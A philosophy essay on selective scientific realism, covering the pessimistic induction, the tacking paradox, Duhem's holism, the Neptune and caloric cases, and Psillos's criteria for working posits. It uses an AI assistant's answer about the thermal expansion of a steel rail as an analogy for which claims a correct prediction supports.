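# Selective Realism: Which Parts of a Successful Theory or AI Answer Deserve Belief

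## Successful theories that turned out false, and correct answers from an AI

Selective realism is a position in the philosophy of science about how much of a successful theory deserves belief. Many scientific theories predicted well, but later scientists judged them false. Selective realists accept this, but hold that a theory's success is still a reason to believe the parts responsible for it. The same question comes up when someone checks one claim from an AI system, finds it correct, and has to decide how much of the rest to believe.

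Selective realism is a limited form of scientific realism. Scientific realists hold that the best theories describe the world truly or approximately truly, including things nobody can perceive with the unaided senses, such as proteins and protons. Antirealists use the same theories and trust most of the same predictions, but many doubt that science gives us good reason to believe its claims about unobservable things.

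### The no-miracles argument

The main argument for realism starts from the success of science. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave it its best-known wording in 1975, when he wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Three years later, according to Bastianelli's *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, he applied the argument to single theories, saying that if a theory were not true, it would be a miracle that it made successful predictions and gave people control over their environment.

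This is an inference to the best explanation, which moves from some facts to whatever would best explain them if true. Physicists and chemists predict many things with astounding accuracy. We would expect roughly that if their theories are at least approximately true. If the theories are far from the truth, the accuracy is an enormous coincidence, and it seems perverse to prefer that explanation. Putnam (1975) also reported how the philosopher Richard Boyd had turned realism into an empirical hypothesis with two parts. The first is that terms in a mature science typically refer, meaning that words like "gene" and "electron" pick out real things. The second is that the laws of a mature science are typically approximately true. Because this hypothesis is empirical, history can count against it.

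Some objections to realism don't rely on the history of science. Bas van Fraassen, an antirealist, argued that theories, like organisms, die out when they are unsuccessful, so nobody should be surprised that the surviving ones are successful. This explains why today's textbooks contain few failures. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Scientific Realism* points out, it may not explain why a particular theory predicts well, which may depend on something in the theory itself.

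Colin Howson and others object to the no-miracles argument on statistical grounds. They compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test, and its approximate truth to having the disease. Suppose the test never misses the disease but gives a false alarm for one healthy person in ten. If 10 people in a group of 1,000 are ill, the test flags those 10 and also 99 of the 990 healthy people. Someone with a positive result then has about a 9% chance of being ill, and anyone who guessed 90% has ignored how rare the disease is. Nobody knows how common approximately true theories are, so nobody can calculate how likely a successful theory is to be one. John Worrall, a realist of a kind, replies that the no-miracles argument was never such a calculation, and that the objection works only against a misleading probabilistic version of it.

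### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, did go to the history. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanatory contexts, had led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. He then listed twelve theories that he thought had been successful in this sense, although their central terms, as far as anyone can now judge, name nothing at all. (Later writers usually print thirteen, the extra one being an ether that was supposed to explain gravity.) Among them are:

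- the caloric theory of heat, on which heat is a fluid that passes from hot bodies to cold ones;
- the phlogiston theory of chemistry, on which a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston;
- the optical ether, a medium filling space, in which light was supposed to be a wave.

The ether is the awkward case for realists. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that the shadow of a circular disc has a bright spot at its centre. Experimenters found the spot, absurd as the prediction sounds. "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" Laudan wrote. He also cited the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

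A realist might reply that the ether theory was at least approximately true. Laudan answered that a theory cannot be close to the truth if its central terms refer to nothing, a condition he expected realists to accept. If there were nothing like genes, for example, a genetic theory would not be approximately true, however well it did in the laboratory. He also pointed to theories that were right about what exists but predicted poorly. Eighteenth-century chemists mostly abandoned the atomic theory because it did so badly, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years.

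Philosophers usually call the resulting argument the pessimistic induction, which holds that many successful past theories were false, so present ones probably are too. Laudan suggested that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* gives two objections. The obvious one is that nobody can tell where this ratio comes from or how to count theories. The more serious one is that the induction ignores the evidence for present theories, as though the case for modern physiology were no better than the case for the four humours.

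The challenge survives both complaints if we drop the forecast about present theories. The philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) gives a version that does not assume that current theories are true. Successful theories of the same subject have contradicted one another, and at most one of the conflicting theories can be true. For example, heat is a fluid according to the caloric theory and the motion of particles according to the later kinetic theory. Both theories had successes, but at least one is wrong about what heat is, so success does not guarantee that a theory is right about its subject.

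### Novel predictions, approximate truth, and belief in parts

Realists responded in part by setting a stricter standard for success. Stathis Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, complained that success in Laudan's sense is too easy to get, because a theorist can make any theory fit the known facts by writing those facts into it. He wanted success to include novel predictions, which are correct predictions of things the theory was not built to fit.

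A fact can be novel in this sense even if people knew it before the theory existed. People knew about the tides long before Newton, but he did not use them in constructing his theory of gravitation, so when the theory yielded the tides, that counted in its favour. Psillos excluded ad hoc accommodation, where the theorist uses the fact in building the theory or patches an existing theory solely to recover the fact. He still gave extra weight to effects that were unknown when the theory predicted them, like the bright spot, because a theorist cannot force a theory to fit a fact that nobody has yet seen.

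Psillos also restricted the argument to mature sciences, those with a settled body of background beliefs that rival theories share. For heat, these included the impossibility of perpetual motion and the principle that heat flows only from warm bodies to cold ones. Laudan had already objected that some realists defined a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, which makes the continuity they claimed to find in history true by definition. Psillos's test avoids this problem, though when a body of belief becomes settled is plainly a matter of judgement.

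The two conditions shorten the list a good deal. Humoral medicine fails the maturity test, and Psillos doubted that the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy ever had any genuine success. But he accepted that the caloric theory and the nineteenth-century ether theories, which are false, pass both tests.

A successful theory that turned out false may still be approximately true, meaning that it is wrong in places but still a good description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates this with the number of planets in the solar system. There are eight, so the statements that there are nine and that there are nine billion are both false, but the first is far closer to the truth. Psillos's working definition is that a theory is approximately true if it describes a world similar to the actual one in its most central or relevant features. This leaves open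 who decides which features are central.

Attempts to define approximate truth more exactly have gone badly. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false ones and no fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that on this definition no false theory is ever closer to the truth than any other. Part of the reason is that adding a truth to a false theory also adds a falsehood. Suppose a theory implies a falsehood *f*, and somebody adds a truth *t* that it did not imply before. The new theory also implies "*f* and *t*", which is a new falsehood, so it does not count as closer to the truth. Laudan had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote that realists had not explained approximate truth clearly enough to show that it would lead to success. The notion causes no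 trouble for single numbers, as in the case of the planets. But Fresnel's theory was right about the bright spot and wrong about the medium, and whether such a theory counts as approximately true depends largely on which of those one calls central.

So realists stopped defending whole theories. Laudan had described the typical realist as someone who takes the evidence for a theory to be evidence for everything it asserts. Psillos gave up that assumption. His strategy, which he called *divide et impera* (divide and rule), was to believe only the posits responsible for a theory's success. A posit is a proposition that a theory asserts, such as "heat is a fluid". Posits needed for a success are now called working posits, and the others are called idle. Structural realists instead believe a theory's account of relations, usually its equations, and reserve judgement on what the related things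 are.

Laudan anticipated this kind of move and thought it would make realists give up too much. If a test bears on only parts of a theory, then even a very successful theory may contain untested central claims, and realists lose their reason to believe the deep claims that realism was supposed to protect. Whether they lose this much depends on which claims get credit, meaning the added reason a success gives us to believe a claim. If some claims about unobservable things get credit, there is still a realism to defend.

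### The steel rail

The same puzzle arises with AI assistants, most of which are built on language models. A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers take a large neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on an enormous amount of text to predict each next fragment from what came before. They then train it further to give useful answers. The model writes its reply one fragment at a time, computing each from the question and what it has already written. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

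Suppose that a user asks how much a 30 m steel rail lengthens when its temperature goes from −10 to 35 °C. The assistant answers 16.2 mm. Its reply has several other things in it:

- The steps. The temperature rises by 45 degrees, the rail is 30,000 mm long, and 30,000 × 45 × 0.000012 = 16.2.
- A background claim, which the assistant states without arguing for it: steel lengthens by 12 millionths of its length per degree.
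- An explanation. Atoms in the warmer metal move more vigorously and sit, on average, a little further apart.
- A remark on railway history, to the effect that the builders of early railways left gaps between the rails for this reason.

The user lays the rail on rollers so that it can expand freely, measures it at both temperatures, and finds it 16.2 mm longer. The assistant's answer is right, and it was checkable, meaning that the user could confirm it without relying on the assistant.

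The measurement also gives some support to the rate of expansion in the reply, because the number was calculated from that rate, at least on paper, and a badly wrong rate would have needed another error to cancel it. It doesn't support the railway remark, which could be false without changing the length of the rail. The rate is only approximately true, in the same harmless sense as the claim that there are nine planets, since it differs between steels and changes slightly with temperature.

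The explanation describes what heat does inside the metal, so it is the part a realist would most like to believe, but the arithmetic never used it. A caloric theorist in 1800 who knew the expansion rate could have done the same multiplication, got the same 16.2 mm, and explained it by a fluid that pushes the metal's particles apart.

A scientific theory and an AI answer like this one both make many claims, of which people can check only a few. When those few turn out to be right, people are tempted to believe the rest. Those unchecked claims are also where people most need indirect support, since they don't need it for something they have just measured, such as the length of a rail.

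The demand for novelty also applies to an AI's answers, but it is harder to check. Physics textbooks have long included problems about steel rails, and the training text very likely contains many of them. An assistant that reproduced the answer to a stored exercise would resemble Psillos's theorist who puts the known fact in by hand. The user who measured the rail can't easily tell whether the assistant did this, though it would be less likely if the length and the two temperatures were unusual.

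A theory differs from an AI assistant in that it is a set of propositions, and what follows from them does not depend on who believes them or why. The bright spot would follow from Fresnel's wave theory however he had arrived at it. Philosophers disagree about which posits a derivation needed, but they can examine the derivation itself. An AI assistant asserts propositions, and in that respect it is more like a witness. A witness's record of being right gives people some reason to trust the next statement, at least on similar matters, even when that statement has no logical connection to the earlier ones.

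A network generates the steps in its chain of thought the same way it generates the answer, and those steps need not describe the internal calculation that determined the answer. Researchers can test this by changing or deleting a step and seeing whether the answer changes. The user with the rail has only the reply, and can't tell from it whether the multiplication on the screen determined the figure of 16.2 or the network would have printed 16.2 whatever the steps were.

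## Why a correct prediction does not support everything asserted with it

The user's measurement of the steel rail supported the assistant's rate of expansion but not its remark about early railways. Most people would agree, though few could state the rule behind that judgement. Selective realists need such a rule, but the simplest candidates support either every claim made alongside a correct prediction or too few of them.

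### The tacking problem

A natural first account of confirmation, which philosophers call hypothetico-deductive, is that a true prediction supports whatever theory implied it. *Confirmation* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if H and some background assumptions together entail E, and the background assumptions alone do not. "Confirms" here means only "supports".

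If H entails E, then "H and X" also entails E for any other claim X, because adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. By this rule, E confirms "H and X" too. The length of the rail then confirms the combined claim that steel lengthens by 12 millionths of its length per degree and that Napoleon disliked cats.

A realist could accept this, since the conjunction did imply something true. A second rule causes the more serious problem. In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel required that evidence for a claim also be evidence for whatever the claim entails. He reasonably wanted observations of white swans to support "the next swan will be white" by supporting "all swans are white". But "H and X" entails X, so under both rules the length of the rail confirms that Napoleon disliked cats. The argument works for any X, so, as *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox*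 (2013) points out, evidence that confirms any hypothesis confirms every other one too.

The philosopher Theo Kuipers accepted that E confirms the conjunction, because under the first rule alone E still doesn't confirm X by itself. But that rule is too strict on its own, since it lets evidence support only claims that entail it. "The next swan will be white" does not entail that earlier swans were white, so under this rule a million white swans would not support it.

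### The same problem with probabilities

Bayesian philosophers represent degrees of belief as probabilities. When evidence arrives, they multiply the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability.

Suppose H starts at 0.2. The prediction E is certain if H is true and has a probability of 0.3 if H is false. X starts at 0.5 and has nothing to do with either of them. That leaves four possibilities:

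| Possibility | Before | Chance of E | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and X | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| H without X | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| X without H | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.273 |
| neither | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.273 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.44, and dividing each entry by 0.44 gives the last column. The probability of H rises from 0.2 to about 0.45, and that of "H and X" rises from 0.1 to about 0.23. The probability of X stays at 0.5 (0.227 + 0.273).

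The conjunction becomes more probable while X's probability stays the same, so Hempel's rule fails. Some consequences of H even become less probable. H entails "either H is true or the prediction will fail", which had a probability of 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.76 before the test. Once the prediction has come true, this claim is only as probable as H, 0.45.

H is also still more likely to be false than true. Some philosophers call a claim confirmed only if its probability is above one half, and by that definition H is not confirmed. Credit is the rise in a claim's probability, so H can get a good deal of credit even though it does not yet deserve belief.

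Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, proved how far the example generalises. They call X irrelevant if adding it to H leaves the probability of E unchanged. Whenever E confirms H, it then confirms "H and X" too, so the Bayesian cannot escape that part of the problem. But on two of three common ways of measuring the gain, the conjunction gains less, unless H already makes X certain:

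- Subtract the old probability from the new one. H gains 0.25 and the conjunction 0.13. The second figure is the first multiplied by the probability of X given H, here 0.5.
- Divide the probability of E if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. H gets 3.3 and the conjunction 2.6.
- Divide the new probability by the old one. Both get 2.3, so on this measure the irrelevant addition costs nothing.

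Not everyone accepts that a smaller gain solves the problem. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objected that this reply depends on the choice of measure and only softens the clash with intuition. He thought the intuition was wrong and the conjunction really is confirmed. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* instead sides with Clark Glymour, who thought the smaller gain barely addresses the real problem. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, found a further paradox with evidence against H. On the subtraction measure, for instance, evidence that lowers the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.1 might lower that of "H and X" only from 0.1 to 0.05, so adding an irrelevant claim to a theory apparently weakens the evidence against it.

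For selective realism, the important figure is the probability of the added claim X, which stays at 0.5. This depends on X being unconnected with the hypothesis H, but Hawthorne and Fitelson's definition of irrelevance allows a connection. In their example, H is that a coin is fair, E that the first toss lands heads, and X that the second does. If the coin is fair, the second toss has no bearing on the first, so X is an irrelevant addition to H, yet H affects how likely X is.

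Suppose instead that X has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false, and still makes no difference to E once we know whether H is true. The probability of X again starts at 0.5, but the successful prediction now raises it to 0.63, although nobody used X to make the prediction. So selective realists can say that a successful prediction supports an idle posit only through a working posit, but they shouldn't say that it never supports an idle posit.

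### Which part did the evidence test?

These examples start with H already separated from X, but a theory can be divided into parts in more than one way. A theory with the axioms "H" and "X" has exactly the same content as one with the axioms "X" and "X is true if and only if H is true". In the second version, though, we can't derive the prediction E without X, the claim about Napoleon, because the other axiom alone doesn't settle whether H is true.

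Glymour tried to identify which part of a theory a piece of evidence tests. He called his method bootstrapping because it uses parts of a theory to test that theory. A hypothesis passes if the measurements, together with the rest of the theory, yield an instance of the hypothesis, and if some other possible measurements would not have done so. The second condition rules out tests that the hypothesis could not have failed.

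The rail first lengthens by 16.2 mm when warmed by 45 degrees, from which the user can calculate an expansion rate of 12 millionths per degree. If that rate is constant, warming the rail by 10 more degrees should lengthen it by another 3.6 mm. A gain of 5 mm would count against a constant rate, so the two measurements test that hypothesis. No measurement of the rail's length is an instance of, or a counterexample to, a claim about Napoleon.

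Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on evidential relevance*, found examples where Glymour's bootstrapping account still confirms plainly irrelevant claims. He blamed the approach rather than its details, because bootstrapping, like the hypothetico-deductive rule, tries to determine what is relevant from the logical structure of a theory's consequences. Glymour revised the account, but in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping* (1990) Christensen argued that the revision failed completely and that similar repairs would too.

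Ken Gemes and Gerhard Schurz worked on how to divide a theory into parts. They consider only its content parts, which are roughly the consequences that belong to its claims. Schurz builds these from elements that cannot be split into shorter claims and that the theory would no longer entail if any component were replaced by an arbitrary statement.

The second condition excludes "either H is true or the prediction will fail", because H entails "either H is true or Y" for any Y. It also handles the rewritten axioms. "X if and only if H" splits into "if X, then H" and "if H, then X". The theory entails the first whatever replaces X, and the second whatever replaces H, so neither counts as a part, which leaves H and X.

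On Schurz's account, evidence fully and genuinely confirms a theory only if it raises the probability of every content part that goes beyond the evidence. "H and X" fails this test because the probability of X stays at 0.5. This is close to what a selective realist wants, but the account relies on which claims are shortest, and that depends on the vocabulary. In a language with a single word for "X if and only if H", that claim would be as short as any other. Scientists would have to agree on which vocabulary is natural, and logic doesn't determine that.

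### Duhem's groups

The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a different difficulty, which remains even when everyone agrees on what the parts are. According to Brenner's *Holism a century ago* (1990), Duhem stated in 1894 that "an experiment in physics can never condemn an isolated hypothesis", only a whole group. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one hypothesis in the group is unacceptable, but, as Duhem writes in a passage quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975), "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

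If the rail had lengthened by only 14 mm, the assistant's rate might have been wrong for that steel, the thermometer might have been faulty, or the rail might have stuck on its rollers. The prediction that the user would read off 16.2 mm depended on the rate being right, the thermometer working, and the rail moving freely.

Duhem was writing about failed predictions. Holists extend his point to successful ones, holding that if only a group of hypotheses can fail a test, only a group can pass one. The user's reading of 16.2 mm would also fit a rate that was too high and a rail that stuck just enough to hide the error.

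Probability theory partly supports the holist. Suppose H consists of two independent posits, A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.5, both needed to derive the prediction. H then has probability 0.2, as before, and success still raises it to 0.45. The effect on A and B depends on how likely the prediction was if only one of them, or neither, was true, which the earlier figures did not specify.

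If the chance was 0.3 in each of those cases, A rises to 0.59 and B to 0.66. If instead the prediction was bound to fail with exactly one of them true and had a chance of 0.8 with both false, its overall chance given that H is false is still 0.3, and H still rises to 0.45. But A now rises only to 0.45, and B falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The prediction's success is therefore a reason to believe B slightly less, even though the derivation needed B.

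So knowing that a group of posits entailed a true prediction doesn't settle how its members share the credit.

### Neptune

By the 1840s the planet Uranus was not moving as astronomers had calculated. Their calculations relied on, among other things, Newton's law of gravitation and the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both kept Newton's law and dropped the second assumption. They used the irregularities in Uranus's motion to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be.

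For that they needed its rough distance from the Sun, which they took from the Titius-Bode law. The law is a numerical pattern in which adding 4 to each number in the series 0, 3, 6, 12 and so on, then dividing by 10, gives roughly the mean distances of the planets from the Sun in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun). The law had put a planet beyond Saturn at 19.6 units, and William Herschel then found Uranus at 19.2. For the next planet it gives 38.8.

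Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, notes that both men used the law only as an initial guide. According to Astronomy (2022), Adams made six calculations, and all but the last relied on it. They ended up assuming somewhat smaller distances than the law gives. In September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within one degree of the place. Lyons set their final assumptions beside modern values:

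| | Le Verrier | Adams | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (astronomical units) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.05 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 35.7 | 50 | about 17 |
| Eccentricity of the orbit (circle = 0) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |

Le Verrier placed Neptune six astronomical units (six times the Earth's distance from the Sun) too far out and gave it twice its actual mass. Adams's figures for distance and mass were worse, and his predicted position in the sky was off by about two and a half degrees. The Titius-Bode law put Neptune nearly nine astronomical units too far out, and astronomers now attribute the law's earlier successes largely to coincidence.

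The errors partly offset one another. A heavier planet farther away can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a lighter one nearby. Le Verrier's orbit was also so elongated that his planet would have been only about 33 astronomical units from the Sun in 1846, much closer to Neptune's true distance than his planet's average distance was. Nobody could have learned this from Galle's observation alone.

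Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with the calculations. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun, but no such planet exists. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory. Both cases began with a mismatch between a planet's motion and Newton's law of gravitation, but the first arose because the calculations left out a planet and the second because the law was wrong.

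### Can the members of a group earn credit?

Holists conclude from cases like the discovery of Neptune that a successful prediction supports only the whole group of claims used to make it. In 1846, astronomers could not have worked out where to point a telescope from Newton's law of gravitation alone. They also needed the past positions of Uranus, the masses of the other planets, some assumption about the new planet's orbit, and an account of how telescopes work. The calculation succeeded even though it combined Newton's law with a false distance for the new planet. Holists say we may use the same group of claims for similar predictions, but have no reason to believe one of them and not another.

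Lyons raises a related objection to selective realism, though he doesn't argue for holism. If the posits that scientists actually used get credit for a successful prediction, then the wrong distance, mass and eccentricity get credit too, and following selective realism means believing falsehoods.

The holist and the selective realist agree that a correct prediction doesn't support tacked-on claims. Duhem's group contains the hypotheses used to make the prediction, and a remark about Napoleon isn't among them. A holist who put everything Le Verrier believed into the group would face the tacking problem again. So even the holist needs some standard of relevance, and the two disagree only about how the prediction's success bears on the hypotheses within the group.

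Selective realists reply that a posit can be tested in combination with more than one set of assumptions. Newton's law also accounted for the tides, the flattened shape of the Earth and the return of Halley's comet, each time with different assumptions. Le Verrier's figure of 36.15 astronomical units for Neptune's distance had no such successes elsewhere. He and Adams assumed different distances and masses for the planet and still pointed to roughly the same part of the sky, which suggests that the result didn't depend on either man's exact figures.

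The example with A and B shows how this shifts credit. In the version where the prediction had a 0.3 chance unless both were true, its success raised the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.59 and of B from 0.5 to 0.66. Suppose A then yields a second successful prediction with a new independent posit C, which starts at 0.5, and the chances are the same as before. A rises to 0.76. B, which was not used this time, rises only to 0.70, and it rises at all only because the first success tied it to A. A has now overtaken B, so the two experiments together begin to show which posit deserves the credit, which neither could show alone.

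I find this reply convincing against the strict holist, at least where scientists have used a posit in many different settings. But it doesn't answer Lyons, who also counts Newton's instantaneous attraction between bodies among the false posits, since general relativity has no such force. By selective realists' own standard, this posit should have earned more credit than almost any other in the history of physics. They must either accept that a false posit can earn a great deal of credit or find something narrower in Newton's law that deserves the credit.

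### The railway remark

The assistant calculated the 16.2 mm expansion from the expansion rate, the rail's length and the two temperatures. The measurement supports these as a group, in Duhem's sense, along with the user's thermometer and rollers. The assistant also remarked that early railway builders left gaps between the rails, but it didn't use this claim in the calculation. Someone who already knew that metal expands in the heat and gave the claim a probability of 0.5 before the measurement should still give it 0.5 afterwards. Someone who had doubted that rails expand would have a reason to raise the probability, but only because expansion would have given the builders a motive to leave gaps.

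A defender could still bring the remark into the group by adding the assumption "if early builders left gaps, this rail will lengthen by 16.2 mm". The remark and the assumption together entail the measurement, so by the hypothetico-deductive rule the measurement confirms the remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this trick works for any hypothesis consistent with the evidence.

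Physicists have had the chance to use something like it. When wave theorists deduced one optical effect after another, many who thought light consists of particles adjusted their other assumptions until they could deduce the same effects. Taken strictly, the rule let them claim as much support as the wave theorists, but they didn't claim it. Duhem, who knew the case well, wrote that logic "is not the only rule for our judgments". The added assumption about the rail has the same defect as their adjusted assumptions, only more plainly, because the only reason to accept it is that it gives the right number.

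The user may still trust the remark a little more because the assistant got the rail's length right. But that support would depend on how reliable the assistant is about railway history, and getting the length right is poor evidence of that.

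## Posits that produced the success and posits that did not

Selective realists need a way to tell which posits in a group produced a correct prediction. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed one in *The Advancement of Science* (1993). He distinguished working posits, the things scientists refer to when they solve problems with a theory, from presuppositional posits, the things that apparently have to exist if those solutions are true. The ether was presuppositional, because Fresnel calculated with light waves and assumed that they needed a medium. Kitcher told realists to believe in the parts of a theory that scientists actually used and to set aside the "idle wheels".

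Kitcher's posits are things, such as the ether. Psillos and most later writers treat posits as propositions, such as "the ether exists", because a proposition can be a premise in a derivation. Psillos also said realists have to show that the laws and mechanisms behind a past theory's successes survive in present science. A working posit that turns out to be plainly false counts against his view.

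### Psillos's criterion

Suppose that a posit H, the theory's other posits H′ and some auxiliary assumptions A, such as measured values, together entail a correct prediction P. According to Psillos, H contributes indispensably to P if it passes two tests:

- **Deletion.** H′ and A cannot yield P without H.
- **Replacement.** No other available hypothesis that is consistent with H′ and A can take H's place in the derivation without loss.

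The assistant's explanation of why steel expands fails the deletion test, since the arithmetic never used it. The expansion rate passes.

The replacement test is for posits that contain more than the derivation needs. A caloric theorist might have asserted, as a single posit, that heat is a fluid that lengthens steel by 12 millionths of its length per degree. The calculation fails if this posit is deleted, but it still works if the posit is replaced with the expansion rate alone.

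Without a restriction, the replacement test would exclude every posit. Anyone can replace H with "if H′ and A are true, then P", which together with H′ and A always yields the right prediction. Psillos therefore requires that a replacement be independently motivated, not ad hoc, and potentially explanatory.

### Laplace and the speed of sound

Most of the philosophical debate about these tests concerns the caloric theory, especially its success with the speed of sound. Sound travels through air as a series of compressions, and it travels faster the more a given compression raises the pressure. Newton assumed that the air stays at the same temperature, in which case compressing it by 1% raises its pressure by 1%. This gives a speed of √(p/ρ), where p is the air's pressure and ρ its density.

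Finn (1964), in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, reports that Newton calculated the speed of sound as 968 feet per second in the first edition of his *Principia* and 979 in the second. By then John Flamsteed and Edmund Halley had measured 1,142 by timing the gap between the flash and the bang of a distant gun. Newton explained the difference by supposing that the particles of air take up a tenth of the distance between them and that sound crosses the particles instantly. This raised his figure to 1,088, and he thought water vapour might account for the rest. Eighteenth-century physicists dismissed this explanation but could not find a better one.

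By 1802 Pierre-Simon Laplace had correctly explained why Newton's calculated speed of sound was too low. Compressing air warms it, and the compressions in a sound wave are too brief for the heat to escape. The warming adds to the pressure, so compressing the air by 1% raises its pressure by about 1.4%. The speed of sound is then √(1.4 × p/ρ), where p is pressure and ρ is density, which raises Newton's figure from 979 to 1,158 feet per second.

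The 1.4 is the ratio of two specific heats. A specific heat is the amount of heat that warms a given mass of a substance by one degree. Air needs more heat if it can expand as it warms (0.242, on a scale where water needs 1) than if it can't (0.173). Laplace stated the rule correctly in 1816, but nobody had yet measured the ratio well, so he used the caloric theory to get a value for it.

Laplace thought that gas molecules repel one another because of the caloric around them, and that compression releases some latent caloric as warmth. Delaroche and Bérard had found that when they raised the pressure of air by 36%, the same volume gave off 24% more heat as it cooled. Laplace assumed that the pressure of a fixed volume of air rises in proportion to its caloric. He divided 0.36 by 0.24 to get 1.5, which gave a speed of sound of 345 metres per second, against a measured 337.

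The agreement was an accident. If Delaroche and Bérard had measured correctly, they would have found 36% more heat. The same reasoning would then have given 0.36/0.36 = 1, leaving Newton's value for the speed of sound unchanged.

Laplace kept changing his theory of heat. In 1821 he adopted a version that predicted too high a speed of sound, so he supposed that some of the heat escaped after all. A year later he decided that the heat stayed in the air but became latent. In 1823 he used a ratio that Gay-Lussac and Welter had measured directly.

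| Year | Ratio | Source of the ratio | Calculated speed (m/s) | Measured speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | 1.5 | Caloric theory and the faulty data | 345.4 | 337.2 |
| 1822 | 1.6 | Revised caloric theory and the same data | about 358 | 337.2 |
| 1823 | 1.3748 | Direct measurement | 337.7 | 340.9 |

Gay-Lussac and Welter apparently worked much as Clément and Desormes had a few years before. They started with a closed flask of air slightly below atmospheric pressure and opened a valve for a moment. Air rushed in, compressed the air already there and warmed it. After they closed the valve, the flask cooled and the pressure dropped a little.

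Suppose the pressure starts 10 mm of mercury below atmospheric pressure and ends 2.7 mm below it. Compression raised the pressure by 10 mm while the air kept its heat, but by only 7.3 mm once the heat had escaped. The ratio is 10/7.3, or 1.37. The experiment doesn't require knowing what heat is, and Finn calls Laplace's calculation of 1823 "essentially independent of any theory of heat".

### Was caloric idle?

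Psillos argued that the successful laws of the caloric theorists, including the law for air that warms under compression, did not depend on heat being a material substance. Laplace's 1823 calculation of the speed of sound supports this. The posit that heat is a fluid fails the deletion test, since the measured ratio of specific heats gives the speed without it. The posit that the heat of compression has no time to escape does better. Without it, the calculation gives Newton's figure, which was too low, and Newton's own correction, which assumed that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly, was ad hoc.

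People with other views about heat could also use Laplace's correction. In 1823 Siméon Denis Poisson calculated the speed of sound without committing himself to any theory of heat, and his result was almost as accurate as Laplace's. In 1847 James Joule, whose experiments helped to establish that heat is a form of energy, worked out how much compression warms air. He said that the result "fully confirms the theory of Laplace".

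Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replied that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, so caloric remains a good case for Laudan. The 1816 calculation supports him, because Laplace could not have derived a ratio from Delaroche and Bérard's figures without an assumption about caloric and pressure. The nineteenth-century historian of science Whewell wrote that Laplace's theory of gases "goes entirely upon the materiality of heat".

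So caloric was a working posit in 1816 and an idle one in 1823. The 1816 result still isn't much of a problem for realists, because it was hardly a novel prediction. Laplace was matching a speed of sound that everyone already knew, and Finn found that he had tailored his theory of heat to Delaroche and Bérard's numbers. His changes in 1821 and 1822 were plainly ad hoc, since he made them to bring the calculated speed back down.

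Lyons points out that Chang was concerned with explanatory successes, and that it is unclear whether any of these were novel predictions. I think Psillos and Chang disagree mainly about whether explanatory successes earn a posit credit. Caloric explained why warm things expand and why a pump gets hot, so if they do, it deserves a good deal of credit. Chang also denies that surviving into later theories shows that a posit is true, so he would not be satisfied even if Psillos were right about which posits survived.

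Psillos also relied on what the caloric theorists said about their own theory. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black, who warned that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena". Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks can settle anything, since each side can pick the ones that support it. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy can decide between the rival readings of what Black and Antoine Lavoisier said about heat. But even a full account of what scientists believed, including that Laplace still believed in caloric in 1823, would not show which premises their calculations used.

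Some of the dispute may be about the word "caloric". Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, argues that when scientists abandon a term, this can hide how much of the theory they kept. He asks what we would now be saying if physicists had gone on using the word.

### Lyons's objections

Lyons thinks Psillos's replacement test is a mistake. He says that whether a hypothesis could have been replaced by another has no bearing on whether scientists used it. If realists want to credit the posits that brought about a success, the test will wrongly exclude some of them.

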